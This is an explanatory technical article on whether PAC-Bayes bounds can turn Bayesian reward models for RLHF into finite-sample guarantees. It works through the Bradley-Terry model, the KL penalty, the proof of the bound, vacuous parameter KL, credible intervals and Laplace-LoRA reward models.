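# Can PAC-Bayes bounds turn Bayesian reward models into finite-sample guarantees?

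## Reward models, Bayesian uncertainty and finite-sample guarantees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. The language model, called the policy in this setting, then learns to write responses that score well. The score only approximates the true reward, which the designers want to maximise but nobody can write down.

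A Bayesian reward model attaches a measure of uncertainty to each score. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") is a branch of statistical learning theory that bounds the error of a distribution over models on unseen data. A Bayesian reward model is such a distribution, so a PAC-Bayes bound could give it a guarantee that holds for the finite number of comparisons collected. The scope of that guarantee would depend on how the training works.

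### Comparisons, scores and policies

The standard method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then had contractors rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 other prompts, and trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the policy answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

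The labels are noisy. Pairs of contractors agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. An error rate near 30% is therefore ordinary for this kind of task, and part of it comes from disagreement among people, which more training will not remove.

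RLHF is no longer the only method used to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics problem, for example, is correct. RLHF is still used for qualities that no such program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and much of what people mean by good judgement.

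Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Suppose one response scores 2 and another scores 1. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person picks the first. With scores of 4 and 1 it gives 0.95. With scores of 12 and 11 it gives 0.73 again, because only the difference matters. A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all scores until the human-written answers averaged zero. Training adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is largest for confident mistakes. With scores of 2 and 1, it is 0.31 if the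 person picked the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the person picked the other.

The policy does not simply chase the highest score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started from, and the practice stuck. The policy maximises

average reward − β × response KL.

Response KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy's responses and those of the reference policy, the model from which training started. It is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference. Stiennon and colleagues penalized response KL to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model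 saw in training.

How tightly it does so depends on β. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) explains that the best policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), then rescales. If the reference policy writes two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. A one-point scoring error would therefore distort the policy far more at β = 0.1.

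A reward model can also be used without training the policy any further. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) measures the strength of this selection with the standard formula for its response KL, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which later work showed to be an upper bound. The formula gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Increasing n yields better responses, but also more that the reward model overrates.

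### What makes a reward model Bayesian

Ordinary training produces one setting of the network's weights, and so one score per response. The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a probability distribution over settings of the weights, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how probable the observed choices are under each setting. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by these probabilities to get the posterior, which shifts probability toward settings that fit the comparisons well. Different settings can score the same response differently, so each response has a spread of scores.

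Suppose two settings are equally probable after training. The first scores response A three points above response B, and the second scores A one point below B. Averaging the scores puts A one point ahead, which gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. The Bayesian method instead averages the two settings' predictions, 95% and 27%, and gives 61%. This prediction is more cautious because the settings disagree. Yang and colleagues want that disagreement to grow as responses move away from the training data, where a single network can be confidently wrong.

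Researchers call this kind of doubt epistemic and distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, which is the noise in human choices. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) models the two separately, with one random variable for the ambiguity of preferences and another for the weights of the network's last layer. Collecting more comparisons reduces epistemic uncertainty but doesn't resolve disagreements between labelers who want different things.

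Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with billions of weights, so every Bayesian reward model in use is an approximation. According to the survey in *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common method is the ensemble, which trains several reward models from different random starts and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty. The main alternative is the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained setting of the weights, usually for only a small part of the network. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), that part is a final layer of about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) also restricts the posterior to a low-dimensional subspace of the weights, and updates it with each new comparison.

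So far, the uncertainty has mainly had practical uses. Some developers subtract it from the score, so that the policy is rewarded less for responses on which the reward model is uncertain. Others use it to choose which comparisons humans should label next. Both uses can help even when the uncertainty is only roughly right. *RewardUQ* found that most earlier studies had adopted a single method without comparing it to others, and that the size of the network and the choice of starting model mattered most to the quality of the result.

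### Why uncertainty looks like a route to safety

A safety claim places greater demands on the same uncertainty estimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the basic intuition. If two theories explain the data equally well and one of them predicts that an action will do harm, a system that has settled on the other theory will take the action, while a system that averages over both will assign harm a high enough probability to hold back.

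*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the posterior to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The committee's average estimate of the probability of harm can be wrong if the correct member is in the minority, but the most pessimistic member's estimate can never be lower than the correct member's. The paper therefore bases its bounds on the most cautious theory that is still plausible given the data. For data drawn independently from a fixed source, it proves that such a theory's estimate eventually stays at or above the true probability of harm. The theorem establishes that some finite number of observations is enough, but doesn't give that number.

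The researchers prove a bound for data that may be dependent, and it holds at all times with a chosen probability. It requires a plausibility threshold below the permitted chance of failure multiplied by the prior probability of the true theory. Their test problem was a slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays too much, with 1,024 equally weighted candidate descriptions of the machine. A 5% chance of failure then requires a threshold below about 1 in 20,000, which admits nearly every theory that the data have not all but ruled out. When the researchers set the threshold close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action. The method also assumes that the true theory is among the candidates from the start.

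In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, with no reward for the consequences of its predictions, is unlikely to be dangerous. They acknowledge that this safety is relative to the posterior, which can be wrong when data are scarce or the prior is bad.

Neither work is specifically about reward models, but a Bayesian reward model has the same problem. Its uncertainty is only as trustworthy as its prior and likelihood. PAC-Bayes bounds are attractive here because they hold even when the prior is wrong.

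### Risk, samples and probability

Such a bound requires a loss, which measures how badly a model did on one data point. For a reward model, the simplest loss is 1 if the model gives the higher score to the response the person rejected, and 0 otherwise. The risk is the expected loss on a new comparison, which here is the long-run error rate. We cannot observe the risk, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the comparisons we have. A generalisation bound limits how far the risk can exceed the empirical risk.

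Such bounds usually assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each data point is drawn separately from one unchanging source. Preference data can violate this assumption. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the InstructGPT prompts could give over a million, but comparisons that share a prompt are correlated. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit, so they treated those from each prompt as a single unit. A bound that counted each comparison as independent would overstate the evidence. The prompts were also clustered, since one user could supply up to 200.

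If the assumption holds, a reward model fixed in advance can be tested on 10,000 independent comparisons. If it gets 28% of them wrong, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 20,000), or 1.2 percentage points. The risk is then at most 29.2%, with probability 95% over the draw of the data.

The phrase "over the draw of the data" means that the randomness is in which data are sampled. If many teams each collected 10,000 comparisons from the same source and computed a bound in the same way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true risk, and no team could tell from its own data whether its bound was too low. The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that this particular model is good given these particular comparisons.

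The calculation does not hold for a trained model, because that model was not fixed in advance. Suppose a million models score responses by coin flip and are checked on 20 comparisons. On average about one of them will get all 20 right, and anyone who picks that model will report an empirical risk of zero when its true risk is 50%. One remedy is to hold some comparisons out of training and test only on those. Another is to use PAC-Bayes bounds, which allow the same data to be used for both training and the guarantee, but which get looser as learning moves the distribution over models further from the prior. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces them to work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson and to David McAllester, who proved the first bounds of this type.

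### The argument in four inferences

The argument from a Bayesian reward model to a well-behaved policy takes four inferences. It fails if any one of them is unsound, so each will be tested separately.

1. **A Bayesian posterior can be put into a PAC-Bayes bound.** The theorem is about distributions over models, and a Bayesian reward model supplies one, at least approximately.

2. **The resulting number is non-vacuous.** A certificate, meaning a bound worked out to an actual number for a particular trained model, has to rule something out. Flipping a coin picks the wrong response half the time, so an upper limit of 60% on the error rate would be true and worthless. Large networks make this hard, since they have so much freedom to fit their data by luck.

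3. **Low reward-model error implies good policy behaviour.** The bound covers comparisons like those in the training data, whereas the policy writes new responses, and training selects them for high scores. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call this mismatch reward shift and treat it as a source of error separate from the limited number of prompts.

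4. **The guarantee survives continual fine-tuning.** The InstructGPT recipe already allowed for a loop, with fresh comparisons on the latest policy's responses, then a new reward model, then a new policy. By 2026, Lambert writes, leading models go through many such rounds. Each round changes the source of the data on which the previous guarantee relied.

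## The PAC-Bayes theorem and what it promises

A PAC-Bayes bound involves two distributions over models. The analyst fixes the prior, P, without looking at the data used in the bound, and can choose any distribution as the PAC-Bayes posterior, Q, after seeing the data. Neither has to come from Bayes' rule. The bounds apply to any learning algorithm that returns a probability distribution over models, as Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) point out in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*.

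Write w for the weights of one model, R(w) for its risk and r(w) for its empirical risk on n data points. R(Q) and r(Q) are the averages of these quantities over models drawn from Q. For i.i.d. data and any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ].

The parameter KL, written KL(Q‖P), is the average, over models drawn from Q, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as learning concentrates Q on models that had low probability under P. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If Q is P restricted to a set of models with total prior probability q, the parameter KL is ln(1/q). In that case, a parameter KL of 500 nats means that those models had a total prior probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷.

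### An example with 50,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 50,000 independent comparisons and gets a posterior whose models disagree, on average, with 25% of the human choices in the training data. The developer wants a bound that holds with 95% probability, so δ is 0.05 and ln(2√n/δ) is 9.1.

If the parameter KL is 500 nats, the square root is √(509.1/100,000), or 0.071, and the bound on the error rate is 32.1%. With 5,000 nats the bound is 47.4%, barely better than guessing, and at about 6,240 nats it reaches 50% and becomes vacuous. The parameter KL makes up nearly all of the numerator under the square root in each case, since the confidence term adds only nine nats.

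More data reduce the margin slowly. With 200,000 comparisons and the parameter KL still at 500 nats, the margin falls by half, from 7.1 to 3.6 percentage points. In practice the KL would probably rise too, because more data usually pull the posterior further from the prior.

### The proof

Catoni explains in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) that a trained model's empirical risk is not an average of independent terms, because the data used to evaluate the model also determined its weights. The proof therefore applies probability theory only to fixed models and introduces the trained posterior at the end.

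It measures the distance between two error rates a and b with the binary KL divergence,

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

which is the KL divergence between two biased coins. It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they separate.

**A moment bound for one fixed model.** Take a model with true error rate R. If the comparisons are independent, the number of mistakes k follows a binomial distribution, so k mistakes have probability C(n,k) Rᵏ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) counts the ways to choose k items out of n. This is where the proof uses the independence of the data. Now consider the quantity exp(n·kl(k/n‖R)), which is enormous when the observed error rate is far from the true one. It equals (k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ divided by Rᵏ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying by the probability of k mistakes cancels R completely, and the average over datasets is

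Σ C(n,k) (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from 0 to n.

This sum is the same for every model. Each term is a binomial probability, so the sum cannot exceed n + 1. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, used Stirling's approximation for factorials to show that the sum is at most 2√n when n is 8 or more, and that the same limit holds for losses that take values between 0 and 1.

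**Averaging over the prior.** The limit of 2√n holds for each fixed model, so it also holds on average over models drawn from P. We can then swap the order of the two averages, averaging over models first and datasets second. The swap requires the prior to be the same for every dataset, so it would fail if the analyst had centred P on the trained weights, which depend on the dataset. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) likewise uses independence to turn the average of a product into a product of averages, and a data-free prior to permit the swap.

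**Markov's inequality.** Call the average over the prior Z:

Z = average of exp(n·kl(r(w)‖R(w))) over models w drawn from P.

Z varies with the dataset, and its mean is at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So Z is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. According to Maurer, this is the loosest step in the proof.

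**Change of measure.** Z is an average over the prior, but the analyst cares about models drawn from Q. A formula due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan connects the two. For any function h of the weights,

average of h under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of eʰ under P).

The average of eʰ under P equals the average under Q of eʰ times the ratio of P's density to Q's. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so this average is at least exp(average of h under Q − KL(Q‖P)). Taking logarithms gives the formula.

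Setting h to n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)) and using the limit on Z shows that n times the posterior average of kl(r(w)‖R(w)) is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). Because kl is convex, averaging the error rates first can only make it smaller. Hence

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

This is the binary-kl form of the theorem. Pinsker's inequality, 2(a − b)² ≤ kl(a‖b), turns it into the square-root form above.

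### For all posteriors at once

Randomness enters the proof only through Z, which does not depend on Q. So if Z is small for a given dataset, the inequality holds for every posterior simultaneously. An analyst can compute the bound for a hundred posteriors and report the best one without correcting for the search. The analyst can even train the posterior to minimize the bound, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017) did with gradient descent in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*.

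This freedom does not extend to the prior, δ or the sample size. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) stress in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* that all three must be fixed before seeing the data. If a developer keeps buying comparisons until the bound drops below 30%, the sample size depends on the data, and the bound no longer holds at its stated confidence. Chugg and colleagues also prove versions that hold at all sample sizes at once, and for the binary-kl form these are only slightly looser.

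An analyst can try several priors while loosening the bound only slightly. With K priors chosen in advance, the analyst gives each a failure probability of δ/K, which adds ln K to the numerator, or 4.6 nats for a hundred priors. Dziugaite and Roy used a version of this method to choose the width of their prior after training.

Catoni proved a related bound that needs one more number in advance, a positive constant λ:

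R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/8n + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

Here the parameter KL enters without a square root. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* shows that this lets us write down the best posterior exactly, with a formula that closely resembles Bayes' rule.

### When the binary-kl form helps

The binary-kl form has no simple explicit solution for R(Q), but a computer can find the largest error rate that satisfies it. For the 50,000 comparisons, the two forms give:

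| Parameter KL (nats) | Square-root form | Binary-kl form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0% | 25.8% |
| 50 | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| 500 | 32.1% | 31.5% |
| 5,000 | 47.4% | 46.7% |

The differences are small because the training error is 25%. With no training errors, 500 nats would give a bound of 7.1% in the square-root form and 1.0% in the binary-kl form. Reward models rarely get close to zero training error because the people who label the comparisons often disagree, so these models can't get most of the binary-kl form's advantage.

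The other refinements matter even less. David McAllester's 1999 bound had larger constants and would have given 32.3% at 500 nats. Matthias Seeger and John Langford introduced the binary-kl form soon afterwards, and Maurer then replaced log(2n) with log(2√n). For large networks, the main progress has come from reducing the parameter KL.

Dziugaite and Roy's experiment gives an idea of how large the KL and the bound can be in practice. They trained a network with about 471,000 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9, then fitted a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights. The parameter KL was 5,144 nats and the average training error was 2.8%. The binary-kl form gave a bound of 16.1%, while the square-root form would have given about 24%. The error on held-out images was about 3.4%, so the bound held but was loose.

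They also trained the same kind of network on random labels, which contain nothing to learn, and it memorised nearly all of them. The posterior they fitted to it had a parameter KL of 201,131 nats, and the square-root term alone was 1.35. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound was vacuous, as it should have been.

### Discrete priors and description length

When the prior P covers a finite or countable list of models and Q puts all its weight on a single model w, the parameter KL, KL(Q‖P), is ln(1/P(w)). With a uniform prior over M models, this is ln M.

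For the million coin-flipping models from the introduction, choosing one makes the KL term ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Even if the chosen model gets all 20 comparisons right, the square-root bound on its error rate is 69%, so the bound does not show that the model does better than chance.

A list of models can also come from a code. Suppose a decoder, fixed in advance, turns strings of bits into models, and no valid string is the beginning of another. A model with an L-bit string can then have prior probability 2⁻ᴸ, because these probabilities add up to at most 1. The parameter KL for that model is its description length L times ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

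With 50,000 comparisons and 25% training error, the limit of 6,240 nats corresponds to about 9,000 bits, or 1.1 kilobytes. A reward model with a longer description cannot be certified from these data as more accurate than a coin flip. A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up two gigabytes, which is why bounds for language models depend on drastic compression.

### Why a single trained network has infinite parameter KL

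Neural network weights are usually treated as continuous, and the standard prior over them is Gaussian, which gives any exact setting of the weights probability zero. A posterior that consists of a single trained network therefore has no density with respect to this prior, and its parameter KL is infinite. The bound then gives no information, however well the network performs.

The formula for Gaussians shows how this comes about. Let the prior have mean zero and standard deviation σ for each of d weights, and let the posterior have mean m and standard deviation s. Then

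KL(Q‖P) = ‖m‖²/2σ² + (d/2)[s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)].

The first term penalizes moving the mean, and the second penalizes narrowing the distribution. The second term grows without limit as s approaches zero. For a final layer of 512 weights, about the size of the one in the work on Bayesian preference inference described earlier, it is 926 nats when s is a tenth of σ, and each further tenfold reduction in s adds about 1,180.

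In a network with a billion weights, making each weight's posterior just 10% narrower than its prior adds about 10 million nats to the KL divergence, more than a thousand times what 50,000 comparisons can support. Dziugaite and Roy's 5,144 nats average 0.011 per weight. Determining a weight to within a tenth of its prior width takes 1.8 nats, so their posterior could have determined fewer than 1% of the weights that precisely.

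Ensembles, the most common kind of Bayesian reward model, have the same problem as a single network. An ensemble is a distribution over a few exact weight settings, so its parameter KL under a Gaussian prior is also infinite. One remedy is to add random noise to the trained weights, which gives the posterior some width but raises the empirical risk. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, the noise raised the training error from 0.1% to 2.8%. The method works best when the trained network lies in a flat region, where fairly large changes to the weights increase the error only slightly. The other remedy is a discrete prior, which makes the KL of a single network finite.

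### What the guarantee covers

The theorem bounds the average risk of models drawn from Q, so strictly it applies to a system that draws a new model for every comparison it judges. It doesn't bound each model's risk separately. For example, the average error rate could be 32% even if a tenth of the models drawn from Q were wrong 60% of the time and the rest about 29%.

A developer who wants to draw one model and keep it can use a different version of the theorem. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* gives a bound that replaces the parameter KL with the logarithm of the density ratio at the drawn model. The bound's failure probability accounts for randomness in both the data and the draw.

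Most practical systems combine the models instead. If all the models in the posterior vote on which response is better, the majority is wrong only when at least half the posterior is wrong, so the average error on that comparison is at least 50%. The risk of the vote is therefore at most twice R(Q). A vote often does better than its average member, but this bound doesn't reflect that. If R(Q) is at most 32%, the bound only guarantees that the vote's risk is at most 64%.

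If the loss is convex, the loss of the models' average output is never more than the average of their losses, so the PAC-Bayes bound applies in full to the average output. The logarithmic loss used to train reward models is convex in both the score difference and the predicted probability, so the bound carries over to a Bayesian average of either one.

This loss has no upper limit, but the theorem requires one. A developer could cap score differences at 5 points in either direction. The loss would then vary over a range of 5, making the margin in the bound five times as large. In the running example, 500 nats would add 0.36 to the average loss. A training loss of 0.5 would give a bound of 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 a model gets by assigning even odds to every comparison.

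A deep network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of the networks is different from averaging their outputs. A PAC-Bayes bound for networks drawn from the posterior therefore doesn't automatically apply to the network at the posterior's centre. Dziugaite and Roy's bound covers their noisy network but not the trained one they started from, even though the trained one made fewer errors on the test images.

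Reward models that are Bayesian only in a final linear layer are an exception. Averaging the weights of that layer is the same as averaging the scores. If the posterior is also Gaussian, the averaged model always picks the same response as a majority vote, so its error rate is at most twice the PAC-Bayes bound.

### Parameter KL is not response KL

Response KL, the penalty in RLHF training, compares two distributions over text. Parameter KL has the same formula and unit, but it compares two distributions over weights. In a bound for a reward model, these are the reward model's weights, not the policy's.

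A small response KL therefore does not imply a small parameter KL, or vice versa. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 can have a response KL of up to 5.9 nats without changing any weights. Conversely, reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, can move its weights a long way without changing its behaviour. Limiting response KL to 10 nats during training does not give a developer a parameter KL of 10 nats to use in the theorem.

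### Priors that learn from part of the data

The prior must be independent of the data in the bound, but it may depend on any other data. A prior centred on a pretrained language model is valid if the pretraining didn't use the comparisons. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* credits Seeger (2002) with the idea of splitting the dataset. The analyst trains a model on the first part and centres the prior on that model. The posterior may use all the data, but the empirical risk and n in the bound must come only from the second part, because the prior doesn't depend on that part.

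Suppose the developer uses half of the 50,000 comparisons to build the prior. The final posterior disagrees with 25% of the other half, and its parameter KL is only 50 nats because the prior was close to it. The bound is 28.4%, compared with 32.1% for 500 nats and no split. Halving n loosens the bound, but the drop in parameter KL tightens it by more.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, show why a good prior matters. For most PAC-Bayes bounds, they prove that the best achievable result depends only on how the empirical risk is distributed among models drawn from the prior. The number of parameters and the architecture matter only through this distribution. Certifying an error rate of 1.5% with 60,000 images of digits, using Catoni's bound and a failure probability of 3.5%, requires a prior that gives a probability of at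 least 5 × 10⁻¹² to networks with less than 1.65% training error. Even this small probability is far higher than chance would give, since a model that guesses each digit at random would achieve such a low training error with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Splitting the data meets this requirement, but the second half could also serve as a test set. If the developer tested the model from the first half on the remaining 25,000 comparisons and it got 25% wrong, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 25.8%, which is tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues examined 14 published certificates with split-data priors and found that a test-set bound was tighter in 13 of them. The priors were often so narrow that the posterior had hardly moved from them.

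PAC-Bayes has an advantage over a held-out test when the second part of the data improves the posterior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give a toy case with 500 data points and two models, one that makes no errors on the data and one that is wrong half the time. A prior that weights them equally has an average error of 25%, so no test of that prior can yield a bound below 25%. The PAC-Bayes posterior puts almost all its weight on the error-free model, which gives a bound of 6.2%. For a reward model that has already learned most of what it will learn from the first half of the data, a held-out test is simpler and usually gives a tighter bound.

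## How a Bayesian posterior differs from a PAC-Bayes certificate

The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior, including a Bayesian one, provided the developer chose the prior without using the comparisons. The first of the four inferences is sound to that extent. But to get a bound, the developer still has to compute the posterior's parameter KL and empirical risk, and for most Bayesian reward models the parameter KL is infinite or far too large for the bound to be useful.

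### Bayes' rule as the minimiser of a bound

Catoni's bound contains a constant λ that the analyst fixes in advance. Only two of its terms depend on the posterior, so minimising the bound means minimising

λ·r(Q) + KL(Q‖P).

The posterior that minimizes the expression above, Q\*, is the prior multiplied by exp(−λ·r(w)) and rescaled to sum to one. If Z is the average of exp(−λ·r(w)) over the prior, the expression equals KL(Q‖Q\*) − ln Z. Z does not depend on Q, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the expression is smallest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when Q equals Q\*.

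If the loss is the log loss used to train reward models and λ equals n, then exp(−n·r(w)) is the probability that model w gave to all the choices people made. This is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so Q\* is the Bayesian posterior. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) set out this equivalence in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, building on observations by Zhang and Grünwald. They also point out that Z is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the whole dataset averaged over the prior, which Bayesians use to choose between kinds of model. The minimum of the expression is −ln Z, so the kind of model with the highest marginal likelihood also has the lowest bound.

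One example fits polynomials of degree one to seven to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The parameter KL rose with each degree, while the training loss fell sharply between degrees two and three and barely changed after that. Degree three therefore had the highest marginal likelihood.

The constant λ acts as a temperature setting that controls how much weight the data get relative to the prior. Suppose two reward models start out equally probable and have average log losses of 0.5 and 0.7 on ten comparisons. Bayes' rule uses λ = 10 and gives the first model a probability of 88%. With λ = 5, the first model gets 73%, as if there were only five comparisons.

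### The cost of the Bayesian temperature

With λ = n, the bound does not converge to the true risk as n grows, because it includes a constant term of (b − a)²/8 for a loss that ranges from a to b. With score differences capped at 5, as in the earlier example, this term is 3.1, far above the loss of 0.69 from predicting even odds.

Germain and colleagues tried a version with a larger constant on simulated regression data, with the loss clipped between 1 and 4. With a million data points the bound was still 5.8, higher than the largest possible loss. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) notes the same lack of convergence. Setting λ to √n makes the bound converge, but the Bayesian posterior no longer minimises it. In the simulation, this bound gave good guarantees only from about 100,000 data points. A developer can also use the Bayesian posterior in the square-root or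 binary-kl form. The resulting bound is valid, though some other posterior would usually give a lower one.

The marginal likelihood also penalises a large parameter KL much less than a certificate does. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) attributes this to the KL entering the log marginal likelihood directly but entering McAllester's bound under a square root. Suppose a posterior has an average log loss of 0.5 on 50,000 comparisons. The negative log marginal likelihood per comparison is 0.5 + KL/50,000, so the marginal likelihood favours the reward model over a coin flip as long as the KL is below about 9,700 nats. With score differences capped at 5, the square-root bound falls below the coin flip's loss of 0.69 only if the KL is under 140 nats, so a reward model can have strong Bayesian evidence in its favour but no useful certificate.

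Capping the log loss departs from the Bayesian model, but most PAC-Bayes bounds cover the log loss only if it is capped, as *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) explains. Germain and colleagues prove a bound for losses that have no upper limit but are rarely very large. The bound requires a constant that limits how much the loss varies, and in their regression example the formula for that constant includes the length of the true weight vector. They could calculate the constant because they had simulated the data. A reward-model developer doesn't know the true weight vector, and can more easily bound the error rate.

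### Credible intervals and certificates

A Bayesian posterior gives credible intervals. For example, it might assign a 95% probability to people preferring response A to response B between 60% and 70% of the time. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* states that such claims assume the data come from one of the models under consideration. If none of the models is right, the interval can narrow with more data and still be wrong.

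Human preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a probability of 70%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. After 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the posterior concentrates near equal scores for all three responses. Its 95% credible interval for the chance that people prefer A to B is about 49% to 51%, even though the true chance is 70%.

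A PAC-Bayes bound would still hold despite this failure, because it relies on the observed error rate instead of the model's uncertainty estimate and doesn't assume that any model is correct. Reward models drawn from that posterior would be wrong about half the time on the training data, and the bound would correctly show that they are useless.

The certificate is also less informative because it bounds only the average error over all comparisons from the source, whereas a credible interval describes particular responses. A reward model with a certified error rate of 32% could still be wrong on every comparison in a category that makes up 5% of the data. A developer who wants to penalise individual doubtful responses needs the kind of information in the credible interval, which the certificate doesn't validate.

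### Laplace-LoRA reward models

Yang and colleagues build their Bayesian reward models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's original weight matrices unchanged and adds to each the product of two thin matrices, B and A. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3,584-column matrices. At rank 8, the adapter for a square matrix of that width has 57,344 weights, compared with 12.8 million in the matrix itself.

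The Laplace approximation then turns one trained adapter into a distribution over adapters:

1. **Fit.** The developer trains the adapter on the comparisons, with a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance σ² on each weight. Training finds the most probable setting of the weights, θ̂.

2. **Measure the curvature.** The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, records how quickly the log posterior falls as the weights move away from θ̂. In the usual approximation, a comparison contributes p(1 − p)·ggᵀ, where p is the predicted probability of the human choice and g is the gradient of the score difference with respect to the weights. A 50–50 prediction has a factor of 0.25, and a 99% prediction only 0.01.

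3. **Form a Gaussian posterior.** Its mean is θ̂. Its covariance is Σ = (F + I/σ²)⁻¹, where F is the sum of those contributions and I is the identity matrix, as in the formula that *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives. Directions in which F is large become narrow, and the others keep roughly their prior width.

4. **Find the variance of a new score.** The method treats the score as a linear function of the weights near θ̂. If h is the gradient of the new response's score, the variance is Λ = hᵀΣh.

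5. **Penalise the reward.** The system uses r − kΛ or r − k√Λ in place of the score r, where k sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, an adapter might have two weights, each with a prior variance of 1. The comparisons have reduced the first weight's variance to 0.01 and left the second's at 1. Two new responses both score 2. The first response's score depends only on the first weight, and the second response's score only on the second weight, each with a gradient of 1. With a variance penalty and k = 1, their penalised rewards are 2 − 0.01 = 1.99 and 2 − 1 = 1.

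The actual calculation involves more approximation. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes replacing the exact curvature with the Fisher information, an average of squared gradients, and then treating each layer separately, with a compressed form of its matrix. Samplawski and colleagues add that even the compressed matrices take so much memory that the method has to truncate them further.

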